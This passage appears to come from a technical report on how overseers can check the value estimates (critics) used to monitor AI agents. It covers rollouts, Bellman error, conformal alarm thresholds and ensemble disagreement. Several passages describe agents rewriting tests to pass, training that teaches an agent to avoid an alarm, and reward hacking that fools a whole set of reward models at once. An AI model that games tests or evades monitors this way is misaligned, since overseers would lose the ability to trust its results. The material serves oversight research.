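2. Let the current policy attempt these tasks, and pick states at random from the runs. Add some states from the top of the anomaly ranking and some from stretches where the critic's value barely moves.
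3. Record the critic's value for each state.
4. Restore each state and let the same policy finish the task *K* times, with the same tools, time limits and sampling settings.
5. Score every continuation by the outcome that matters to the overseer, and average the scores. If an agent can fake the tests, test results only show how well the critic predicts a pass.
6. Compare the averages with the critic's values.

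The last step checks the critic's overall level, calibration and ordering of actions. The average difference between predictions and outcomes gives the overall offset, and separate averages for low, middle and high predictions test calibration. To test ordering, the overseer restores one state, tries several actions from it, and counts how often the critic gives the better one a higher value. The overseer needs to report results for the extra states from step 2 separately, because they would distort an average meant to describe ordinary steps.

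Researchers who train simulated robots use a small version of this check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic*, collected 100 state-action pairs, sampled 20 of them, and ran the policy 20 times from each. They divided every error by the average true value, so that a state with a true value near zero couldn't produce a huge relative error, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the errors. The standard deviation matters more for ranking states, because the mean error shifts every state's value equally. But with only 20 runs per pair, part of the standard deviation comes from noise in the estimates of the true values.

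Outcomes that the critic trained on can't reliably test its values, because it may have memorised them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the critic was slightly less accurate on new science questions than the average of 40 attempts per question, which had an error of 0.215. The critic's error on its training data was 0.198, so it would have looked more accurate than that average. Held-out outcomes similarly become unreliable as a test once an overseer has used them to choose between critics.

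### How many runs it takes

Suppose a state has a true value of 0.7. A single run returns 1 or 0, so it misses the true value by 0.3 or 0.7. The return is still unbiased, meaning that the average over many runs approaches 0.7. For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard error of an average over *K* runs is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

where *p* is the true chance of success.

| Runs per state | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 or 0.9 |
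|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Comparing two states is harder, because both averages are noisy. Near *p* = 0.5, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(0.5/*K*). With 200 runs from each state, this is 0.05, so a true difference of 0.1 is two standard errors, and the averages rank the states correctly about 98% of the time. With 20 runs from each, the ranking is correct only about 74% of the time, counting ties as half right. An overseer who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 390 runs from each state.

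Confirming a serious mistake takes far fewer runs. In the bug-fixing example, deleting the configuration file lowered the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.25. Eight runs from just before the deletion and eight from just after are enough to make that difference two standard errors. Fresh runs are practical for confirming a large suspected drop, but using them to rank ordinary steps takes a lot of compute.

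An estimate from just two runs can be more accurate than a critic's. Chen and colleagues compared estimates from small samples of runs with those of a critic trained on the benchmark's own data, measuring both against reference values from 20 continuations. The table shows the average absolute errors.

| Kind of task | Critic | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numbers | 0.159 | 0.223 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
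| General mathematics | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.160 | 0.121 |
| Science | 0.198 | 0.272 | 0.188 | 0.134 |
| General questions | 0.185 | 0.283 | 0.139 | 0.114 |
| Programming | 0.144 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.083 |

The small samples would look better than they are if they came from the same 20 continuations as the reference values. Even so, the result suggests using the critic to choose which steps to examine, and fresh runs to check whether something went wrong there.

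### When one outcome per run is enough

Some parts of the check don't require restoring states. The outcome of a finished held-out run is one fresh return for every state in it. An overseer who takes one state from each of 2,000 such runs can measure the critic's average offset with a standard error of about 0.01 and test calibration with the same data. Taking ten states from each run wouldn't make the sample ten times as informative, since all ten share one outcome.

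Single outcomes can also show which of two critics is more accurate. If *Y* is the outcome, 1 or 0, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat V - Y)^2\right] = (\hat V - V)^2 + V(1-V)$$

The second part comes from chance and is the same for every critic. If one critic's Brier score is 0.02 lower than another's on a large sample of the same states, its mean squared distance from the true values is also about 0.02 lower, even though nobody has measured those values.

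Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, apply this idea at every point of a robot's run. They prove that the value function is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. Their comparison includes a baseline that always outputs the average success rate on the training tasks, which an overseer can compute in seconds. Several conventional predictors did little or no better than this baseline.

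Learned predictors with lower Brier scores tended to be better at ranking failed runs above successful ones (rank correlation −0.69). But this ranking compares whole runs, so locating mistakes still requires several runs from neighbouring states.

### Noise in the reference values

A reference value from *K* runs has its own error, which adds to the critic's measured error. If V̄ is the average of the *K* outcomes, then

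$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat V - \bar V)^2\right] = (\hat V - V)^2 + \frac{V(1-V)}{K}$$

With 20 runs and a true value of 0.5, the last term is 0.0125. Suppose one critic has a true mean squared error of 0.01 and another has 0.02. Near *V* = 0.5, the measured errors are 0.0225 and 0.0325, so the better critic's measured error is only 31% lower, although its true error is 50% lower.

An overseer can remove this inflation on average. For each state, the quantity

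$$\frac{\bar V(1-\bar V)}{K-1}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the noise term, so subtracting it from the squared difference corrects the total. If the measured mean squared error is 0.030 and the average correction is 0.0125, the critic's own mean squared error is about 0.0175. The correction works for averages over many states, but can't show which individual references are wrong.

Here too, choosing the steps with the largest measured drops exaggerates those drops, so an overseer who has used fresh runs to find a step needs a new set of runs to measure the drop there.

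### Resets, running time and rare disasters

Restoring a state is easy when a language model only writes text. For an agent that uses tools, the overseer has to restore the files, running programs, databases and clock as well as the conversation. Anything left out can change the chance of success. If the agent has contacted an outside service, exact restoration may be impossible. The overseer can use a simulated copy of the service, but the outcomes then measure the value of acting in the simulation.

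Time is the next obstacle. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to play 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The model needed three to six seconds for each move, and a game of 2048 can last hundreds of moves. Finding the value of a single state from twenty runs of 200 further moves each would take between three and seven hours if the runs were done one after another.

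Yu and colleagues therefore finish the games with random moves. In the game 2048, this produced more than 1,000 runs in under three seconds. The average of 1,000 runs has little noise, but it estimates how well a random player would do from that position, which may be only weakly related to how well the language model would do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these values are in theory worse than the model's own, and use them only as a training signal.

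Random play worked well in 2048, where even careless moves merge some tiles and earn points. The trained model improved as the number of random games per position rose from 10 to 100 and then 1,000. In Sokoban, 10 games worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that random play rarely solves a puzzle, so most returns are zero and the averages for different moves become nearly equal. Extra games only made the estimate of the random player's value more precise.

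Random play can also reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a robot can take a short route with a sharp turn or a long route without one. The robot handles the turn reliably, so it succeeds 95% of the time on the short route and 80% on the long one. A random player might succeed 5% of the time on the short route and 20% on the long one. An overseer who used the random player's results as reference values would wrongly conclude that a correct critic had ranked the routes backwards.

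Using a smaller language model to finish the runs has the same weakness, although the values may be closer. Stopping runs early also changes the quantity being measured, since a run cut off after five moves includes only the reward from those moves. An overseer should compare any such shortcut with full runs of the real policy on a sample of states before relying on it.

Fresh runs can miss rare disasters even with the right policy and a perfect reset. If a disaster follows from a state once in 1,000 runs, there is a 77% chance that 256 runs will contain none. Seeing at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 runs. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1,000 for a disaster, and the agent succeeds in 90% of the runs without a disaster. The true value is about −0.10, but most checks with 256 runs would give about 0.90. A critic's correct prediction of −0.10 would then look far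 too low.

If 256 runs produce no disaster, an overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of disaster is below about 1.2% per run. For severe harms, that limit may be much too high to be reassuring. Adding runs from ordinary states is an inefficient way to lower it. The overseer could instead start runs from states in which the agent has already taken the first dangerous step. Those runs would show what follows, but the overseer would still have to estimate how often the agent takes that step.

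### Why consistent predictions can be wrong

Evaluators can use existing logs, rather than resource-intensive fresh runs, to check a critic's Bellman error, its average TD error in each state. If this error were zero in every state the policy can reach, and γ were below 1, the values would be exact. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* why a small Bellman error gives much weaker assurance.

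Let *e*(*s*) be the critic's error in a state, so that V̂(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *e*(*s*). The true values satisfy *V*(*s*) = 𝔼[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)]. Substituting the critic's values into the Bellman error makes the true values cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \hat V(s')\right] - \hat V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[e(s')\right] - e(s)$$

The Bellman error depends on the difference between the critic's error in one state and its discounted error in the next. If the critic is too high by *c* everywhere, the Bellman error is only (1 − γ)*c* in size, whereas it is (1 + γ)*c* if the critic's errors alternate between +*c* and −*c* from one state to the next.

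With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of size 1. A critic whose errors alternate between about +0.5 and −0.5 has a Bellman error of the same size. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that these are the limits on average. If the average absolute Bellman error is *B*, then

$$\frac{B}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \text{average absolute value error} \;\le\; \frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

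An average Bellman error of 1 is therefore compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Because of the lower limit, a large Bellman error proves that the values are inaccurate, but a small one doesn't show whether they are accurate. With γ = 1, as in most work on language models, the upper limit disappears, although in success-or-failure tasks the values can't be wrong by more than 1 if the critic's output stays between 0 and 1.

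To test whether this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for fixed policies that controlled simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimization, adjusts both neighbouring predictions to make them agree. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, moves each prediction toward a target computed with a fixed copy of the value function. A third fits its predictions to the observed returns. The simulators and policies were deterministic, so random outcomes could not distort the comparison.

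When the policy itself collected a million steps of data, Bellman residual minimization had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then regression on returns. But Bellman residual minimization typically gave the least accurate values of the three. The table compares the two methods that use the Bellman equation. Value errors are shares of the average true value, and the last two rows use data from a much noisier version of the policy.

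| Robot and data | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, policy's own data | 2.54 | 16% | 37.95 | 11% |
| Humanoid, policy's own data | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah, noisy data | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
| Humanoid, noisy data | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

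In the last row, the critic with a Bellman error thousands of times smaller has a value error about six times larger. Missing data explain much of this mismatch. Suppose a log contains the step from one state to the next but nothing after it. If all rewards are zero, both true values are zero, but a critic could output 0.99 for the first state and 1 for the second. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman error for that step is zero even though both values are wrong. The same problem could occur in an overseer's logs if they stop before the task ends.

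When Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one training method at a time, on the policy's own data, critics with lower Bellman errors tended to have more accurate values. A developer can therefore use the Bellman error to follow the progress of one method, but shouldn't use it to choose between critics trained in different ways.

Luck makes the shortcut even less reliable, because a log records TD errors from single steps, not their averages. In the bug-fixing example, the chance of success at the start is 0.60. For an exact critic, the squared TD errors over a run add up to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 on average. A critic that outputs 0.60 at every step has no TD error until the outcome arrives, but its total also averages 0.24, so this measure can't separate the two critics.

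A misleading critic can even have a lower average squared TD error than an exact one. Suppose a critic registers half of the change in value at step 3, when the agent either deletes the file or leaves it alone, and the other half one step later. Its average is lower because the squares of two half-sized changes add up to only half the square of one full-sized change. But it would attribute half of the deletion's effect to the harmless step that follows.

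### Setting an alarm with held-out runs

Split conformal prediction lets an overseer control how often a critic's values cause false alarms, even if the values are inaccurate. "Split" means that the overseer sets the threshold using separate runs from those used to train the critic.

The overseer collects *N* normal runs and records the highest suspicion score in each. The score could be the predicted chance of failure or the size of a drop in value. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the peak at position

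$$\left\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \right\rceil$$

when the peaks are in ascending order. The brackets mean rounding up. A new run sets off the alarm if its score rises above this threshold at any step.

Suppose nine normal runs have peaks of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.55, and the overseer accepts false alarms in 20% of normal runs. The threshold is the peak in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, counting up from the lowest, which is 0.38. If a tenth normal run comes from the same source, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks in the top two, which happens 20% of the time.

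The argument doesn't assume that the critic is accurate, but it does assume that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent runs of the same agent on tasks drawn from the same source meet this requirement. Each run contributes a single peak because the individual steps within a run are not exchangeable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves the limit on false alarms for robot policies, assuming that the old and new runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

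The number of normal runs limits how low a false-alarm rate an overseer can guarantee. A 5% rate needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% rate needs at least 99. The "+1" in the formula also matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the ordinary 95th percentile might be the second-highest peak, which a new normal run exceeds 9.5% of the time. The correction raises the threshold to the highest peak, which lowers the rate to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits this correction and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

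Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested such thresholds on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. Their score measures how unusual the latest camera image is, given the preceding images and the robot's commands, and is not a value estimate. For each task they used 19 successful runs and α = 0.05, so the threshold was the highest score reached in any of the 19 runs.

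With a camera on the robot's wrist, the alarm went off in 2 of 80 new successful runs (2.5%) and caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%). Over four repetitions of the training, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and the detection rate 93.4%. With a fixed camera, the same procedure produced no false alarms but caught only 46% of failures. A threshold can therefore meet its false-alarm target even when the score misses most failures. The wrist camera also caught 99% of the failures that the researchers had induced but only 88% of those that occurred naturally, so tests with induced failures may overstate how well the alarm detects natural ones.

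Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a learned value function for the same purpose. They raise an alarm when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies over the run and is set using held-out successful runs. Their best value-based predictor for unfamiliar tasks had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.85 across six combinations of robot policy and test set. Those scores are useful, but an alarm that rarely goes off during successful runs would still miss many failures.

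Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also compare each task's runs only up to the length of the shortest one. In the simulated tasks, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failing run continues until time runs out. Comparing full runs would therefore give failing runs more steps in which to set off an alarm, even if the score were pure noise.

The promised 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the threshold from any one set can produce a higher rate. The chance that the true rate is above 10% is about one in seven with 19 runs, and about one in 40 with 99 runs and the same target.

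A 5% false alarm rate can also mean many alarms. If an agent completes 1,000 runs a week and ten of them fail, a detector as good as the wrist camera would raise about ten correct alarms and 50 false ones. That is manageable if a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

Exchangeability fails when the developer updates the agent, when customers bring harder tasks, or when training teaches the agent to avoid the alarm. Suppose an overseer sets the alarm threshold on easy tasks, where the predicted chance of failure rarely exceeds 0.2. On hard tasks the prediction may start above 0.5, and almost every normal run will set off the alarm. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores whether training a robot's failure detector on deliberately altered situations makes it more robust to such shifts. A simpler precaution is to reset the threshold using recent runs after each change.

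The choice of "normal" runs matters too. If the overseer counts every run that passed the tests as normal, runs that passed by cheating will help set the threshold. When those runs have high peaks, they raise the threshold and make similar cheating harder to catch. Someone should therefore inspect the calibration runs for cheating, which is feasible with 19 or 99 of them.

An overseer who has enough examples of failure can instead set the alarm threshold to limit missed failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this with states that a person has marked as errors. The threshold limits the chance that the system gives no alarm when the person would have raised one. A 5% limit needs at least 19 marked errors, and a stricter limit can increase false alarms. The guarantee covers only errors that resemble the marked ones, so it offers little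 protection against new kinds of failure.

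## Does disagreement among several value functions reveal their errors?

Disagreement among critics reveals the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. If the errors of every pair of critics have a correlation of 0.9, the spread of their values shows only a tenth of the error variance. Critics built from the same language model can be even more alike. In a 2025 experiment, two of them gave nearly identical values until the researchers trained each on a different set of answers. A large spread is still useful to an overseer because it proves that at least one critic is wrong.

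### Building an ensemble and reading it

An ensemble is a set of critics that each estimate the same return for the same policy. A developer can make the critics differ by giving each one its own random starting weights, training runs, or bootstrapped targets. With its own bootstrapped targets, each critic learns from its own next prediction instead of a shared one.

One use of an ensemble is to combine the predictions into a better estimate. *VaDar* (2026) describes this as the standard remedy for overestimation. It trains ten critics by default and takes, for example, their mean or minimum. The other use is to read the spread as a warning:

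$$S^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat V_i - \hat V_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

If five critics value a state at 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, the mean is 0.70, the minimum is 0.62 and the sample standard deviation *S* is 0.063. A planner in *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) multiplies the critic's influence by *e*<sup>−κσ</sup>, where σ measures the disagreement and κ sets how strongly the planner reacts to it. With κ = 5 and σ = 0.2, the critic's influence falls to 37% of its original level.

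Ranking steps by the minimum of several critics' values is risky. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that, for normally distributed values, the expected minimum falls further below the mean as the number of critics or the spread of their values grows. With ten critics, it is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the agent moves from a state where ten critics agree to one where their values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected minimum drops by about 0.15 even if the true value stays the same. An overseer should rank steps by the mean and report the spread separately.

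For drops in value, the overseer should also calculate the drop for each critic and then compare the results. If one critic's estimate goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's from 0.7 to 0.3, the estimates differ in both states, but both fall by 0.4.

### How much of the error the spread can show

Suppose each critic's error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by *N*²:

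$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The true value cancels when we subtract one critic's prediction from another's, so the difference between two predictions has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). *S*² equals half the average squared difference between pairs, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The table applies both formulas to five critics whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.2.

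| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the mean | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The spread among the critics' estimates overstates the error of their mean when their errors are independent, but understates it by a factor of three when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding critics hardly helps, because even an infinite ensemble would have a typical error of 0.19. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for combinations of language models and reward models.

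*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of judges, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). In one of the paper's audits, four AI judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all four.

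They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Five critics could all output 0.70 whether the true value is 0.70 or 0.40, so no statistic computed from their scores can distinguish the two cases. *RE-SAC* (2026) points out, for instance, that the gap between the mean and the minimum doesn't respond to noise that all the critics share. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a fixed minimum uncertainty to the disagreement between two critics and checks it on held-out data.

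### Where shared errors come from

| What the critics share | Error that all of them can make | What a developer could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Overrating a rare mistake because the few recorded cases happened to end well | The runs each critic sees |
| Reward | Counting rewritten tests as a success | The outcome each critic predicts |
| Architecture | Giving neighbouring states nearly the same value | The type of critic |
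| Starting weights | Confusing two situations that the base model represents alike | The base model |
| Bootstrapped targets | Copying an error in the common target | The target each critic learns from |

Of these, different random seeds change only the starting weights, and often only a small part of them. Most critics for language models start from the same pretrained network, so the seed affects only the new output layer and the order of the training data.

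Errors specific to one critic and errors common to all of them both seem to matter. Shan and colleagues found that ordinary critics differed sharply from seed to seed, which suggests that averaging critics trained with different seeds would help. But larger critics were no more accurate on average, which may reflect a limit that all the averaged critics would share.

### A good average with an uninformative spread

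*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained ten critics at once to control simulated robots. For each update, its algorithm, REDQ, picks two critics at random and uses the lower of their predictions to compute a target for all ten. This extends clipped double Q-learning, which always uses the lower prediction from the same two critics.

To measure the errors, the researchers ran the current policy and compared the ten critics' average with the discounted return that followed each action. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the errors. For most of training, REDQ's values were slightly too low by a nearly uniform amount. Averaging ten critics without taking a minimum gave less uniform errors.

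The theory behind REDQ assumes independent errors with mean zero. Under that assumption, the expected bias of a target depends on how many critics the minimum is taken over, and training more critics only makes the average less noisy. An overseer therefore can't remove a bias by enlarging the ensemble.

A nearly uniform error has little effect on a ranking, so REDQ is good evidence for combining critics when an overseer needs to rank options. The experiment compared only the critics' average with real returns, so it doesn't show whether a large spread between critics indicates an error. All ten critics also learn from the same target, which can make their spread far too small.

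Suppose four critics learn the values along a 100-step run with γ = 1. In every state, each critic makes an independent fitting error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If each critic bootstraps from its own predictions, its errors add up along the run. In the first state, each critic's value is typically off by 0.1, the spread among the critics is also 0.1, and the error of their average is 0.05.

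If all four critics instead learn from the average of their predictions, the error of the average is still 0.05. But the spread is only 0.01, because their shared target passes the same accumulated error to every critic, and they differ only in their latest fitting error.

In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found a worse problem when critics share a deliberately pessimistic target, such as the mean of their values minus the standard deviation. Training a neural network to lower its value for one state can raise its value for another, so a penalty for uncertainty can turn into a bonus as it passes back through the targets. This happened for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 simulations with simple linear critics. With separate targets, the final penalty can't become a bonus because it is a standard deviation, which is never negative.

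Their algorithm, MSG, keeps the targets separate and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation only when it updates the policy. They tested it on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to cross from recorded runs. Versions with shared pessimistic targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics. In one of the largest mazes, MSG scored 73 with 64 critics and 47 with 4, while the best earlier method they compared it with scored 40.

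Ensembles whose critics share most of one network were unreliable in the mazes, although they train much faster than ensembles of separate networks. Compared with training a single network, training 64 outputs on a shared network ran at 88% of the speed, while training 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles sometimes needed an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, such as an expert's runs. That is a concern for oversight, since the logs of a competent agent contain few serious mistakes. The maze scores measure how useful the uncertainty estimates were for choosing actions, not how closely the critics' disagreement matched their errors.

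### Reward models that agree on the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the starting weights matter. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary test data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks.

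In a summarisation task, reward models picked the best of up to 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs, which gave the ensemble more varied starting weights.

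Even the more varied ensemble didn't stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the ensemble's score, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. When they trained a model to improve the quality of its summaries, the summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so averaging the scores didn't help. They suggest that training moved the outputs far from the preference data, where all the models extrapolated the same way.

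These were reward models, but critics trained to predict their scores would inherit the same preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that a reward's error is bounded by a function of measured uncertainty, which includes disagreement among critics. That assumption fails if every critic has learned that rewriting the tests leads to success, because their values would then agree closely despite the error.

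A 2026 audit by Afrin and Shihab gives a similar mixed result. Five judges together picked correct answers to math questions 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges and overrated their picks less. None of the more elaborate ways to combine scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the questions, so the comparison had little power to detect small differences.

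### Two small critics for a language model

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) applied ensembles to PPO for mathematical reasoning, training small critics to guide a larger policy. Two critics built from the same pretrained model and trained on the same answers behaved almost identically, and the second added little.

The remedy was to sample many answers to each problem from the policy and divide them between the critics, so that both critics train on every problem but on different answers. This made their values clearly different and improved the policy. Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each could guide a policy with 14 billion, while a single critic of that size could not. Using more than two critics brought no comparable gain, and taking the mean of the critics' values worked better than taking the minimum.

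Varying the data doesn't always help. Li and colleagues found no improvement in their robot experiments when they gave each critic a different random sample. This may be because the critics already started from independent random weights.

Liu and colleagues also used the spread directly, by stopping the policy from learning on the 20% of tokens where the critics agreed most, on the theory that little was left to learn there. This raised accuracy by about 6 points when the algorithm reused each answer four times. They also excluded the 20% of tokens with the most disagreement from a bonus that encourages varied output. These were mostly adverbs, interjections and other words with little bearing on the reasoning. An overseer who sorted tokens by spread might therefore get a list of unimportant words, and should instead compare the critics' values at the ends of whole steps.

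The researchers compared the spread with the size of the policy's updates, but not with the critics' errors. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar gap. Across 18 simulated robot tasks, early disagreement between two critics in one training run explained 77% of the variation in how much separate runs disagreed. Two critics can therefore help estimate disagreement among separate runs without training them all, but those runs could still share an error.

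According to *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025), the spread also starts high and generally falls during training as the critics become more alike. A fall may mean that the values have become more accurate or only that the critics have learned the same mistake.

### Lack of data and luck

Two states can both have an estimated value of 0.5 for different reasons. In one, the outcome depends on an unreliable test that passes half the time, and the critics have seen thousands of examples. In the other, the agent is using an unfamiliar tool, and three critics output 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome. The second kind is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, can be reduced with more data.

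Disagreement within an ensemble mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, though it doesn't capture all of it. *BCPPO* (2026) warns that disagreement can reflect thin data or unstable training, and that it does not measure the randomness of outcomes or prove an action unsafe. Randomness still affects disagreement indirectly, because critics each trained on only a few random outcomes will estimate the chance of success differently.

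A distributional critic reports aleatoric uncertainty by predicting the range of possible returns as well as their mean. One common design predicts quantiles, such as the return that 10% of runs fall below. If *N* such critics predict means *m*<sub>i</sub> and variances *v*<sub>i</sub>, the variance of their pooled prediction is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2$$

The first term is the variation in outcomes that the critics attribute to chance, and the second is the disagreement among the critics. An overseer should distinguish them, because a large first term may require no action, while a large second term is a reason to check the values. The algorithm that Dorka and colleagues adapted trains an ensemble of quantile critics, but it pools their quantiles and discards the highest ones to reduce overestimation. *UNIQ* reports both kinds of uncertainty by training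 critics that weight high and low outcomes differently.

When the return is either 1 or 0, the distribution adds no information beyond the value *V*, because *V* is the probability of success and already implies a variance of *V*(1 − *V*). Distributional critics are more useful when returns vary in size, for example when an agent usually earns a little and occasionally loses a lot. Even then, 25 evenly spaced quantiles would start at about the second percentile, so a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs would not appear. The predicted range is also learned from data, so in an unfamiliar state it is no more reliable than the predicted mean.

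### What a large disagreement proves

Defenders of ensembles can reply that a warning doesn't have to catch every error to be useful. A large disagreement is informative whatever the correlation, because in every state

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i^2 = (\text{mean error})^2 + \frac{N-1}{N}\,S^2$$

The critics' average squared error therefore can't be smaller than the last term. If two critics output 0.3 and 0.7, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. This disagreement is a reason to run the agent from that state, but it doesn't prove that the ensemble's estimate is bad, because the mean of 0.5 may be exactly right.

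The spread can also rank states well by error while understating the size of every error. If shared and separate errors both grow in unfamiliar states, the states with the largest spread will also have the largest errors, even when the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Whether this happens depends on the critics and the task. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their error.

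### Testing the spread against measured errors

An overseer who has reference values for some held-out states can check this by grouping the states by spread and measuring the error of the critics' mean estimate in each group. The results below are invented for an example with five critics and 300 states. "Typical" means root mean square.

| States | Typical spread | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
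| Third with the smallest spread | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Middle third | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Third with the largest spread | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Here a large spread is a useful warning, since the error in the last group is more than twice that in the first. But where the spread is 0.02, the error is 0.10, so the overseer should use the measured errors in the right-hand column, rather than the spread, as the margin of uncertainty.

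The same data show how much error the critics share:

$$\text{shared error variance} = \text{mean squared error of the mean} - \frac{\text{average } S^2}{N}$$

In the example this is 0.0243 − 0.0058/5 = 0.023. Adding the average *S*² gives each critic's total, 0.029, so the correlation is about 0.8, including any bias the critics share. If the errors were independent, the typical error in the last group would be only 0.05.

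Noise in the reference values would distort this calculation, because every critic is compared with the same reference. Suppose the critics' errors have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.5. With 20 runs per state and true values near 0.5, the measured correlation would be 0.78. Afrin and Shihab's remedy for noisy judges works here too. The overseer splits each state's runs into two batches, subtracts each batch's average from the ensemble's mean, and multiplies the two differences. Averaged over many states, this product estimates the squared error of the ensemble's mean without the noise.

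The spread should also predict errors better than simpler signals, such as the step number or how close the value is to 0.5. Some test states should come from runs in which the agent cheated, with errors measured against the real outcome, because critics trained on the same reward are most likely to agree on a wrong value there.

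## What can doubly robust estimators establish when fresh outcomes are scarce?

An overseer who has only old logs can estimate how well a policy does on average by correcting a critic's predictions with weighted outcomes from the logs. This doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the critic or the weights are right. If both are wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. In one such simulation in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008), it made the error 91 times as large. An overseer can use this method to detect that a critic's predictions are too high or too low on average in a group of states, but not to confirm whether the critic ranks individual steps correctly.

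### Judging one policy from another's logs

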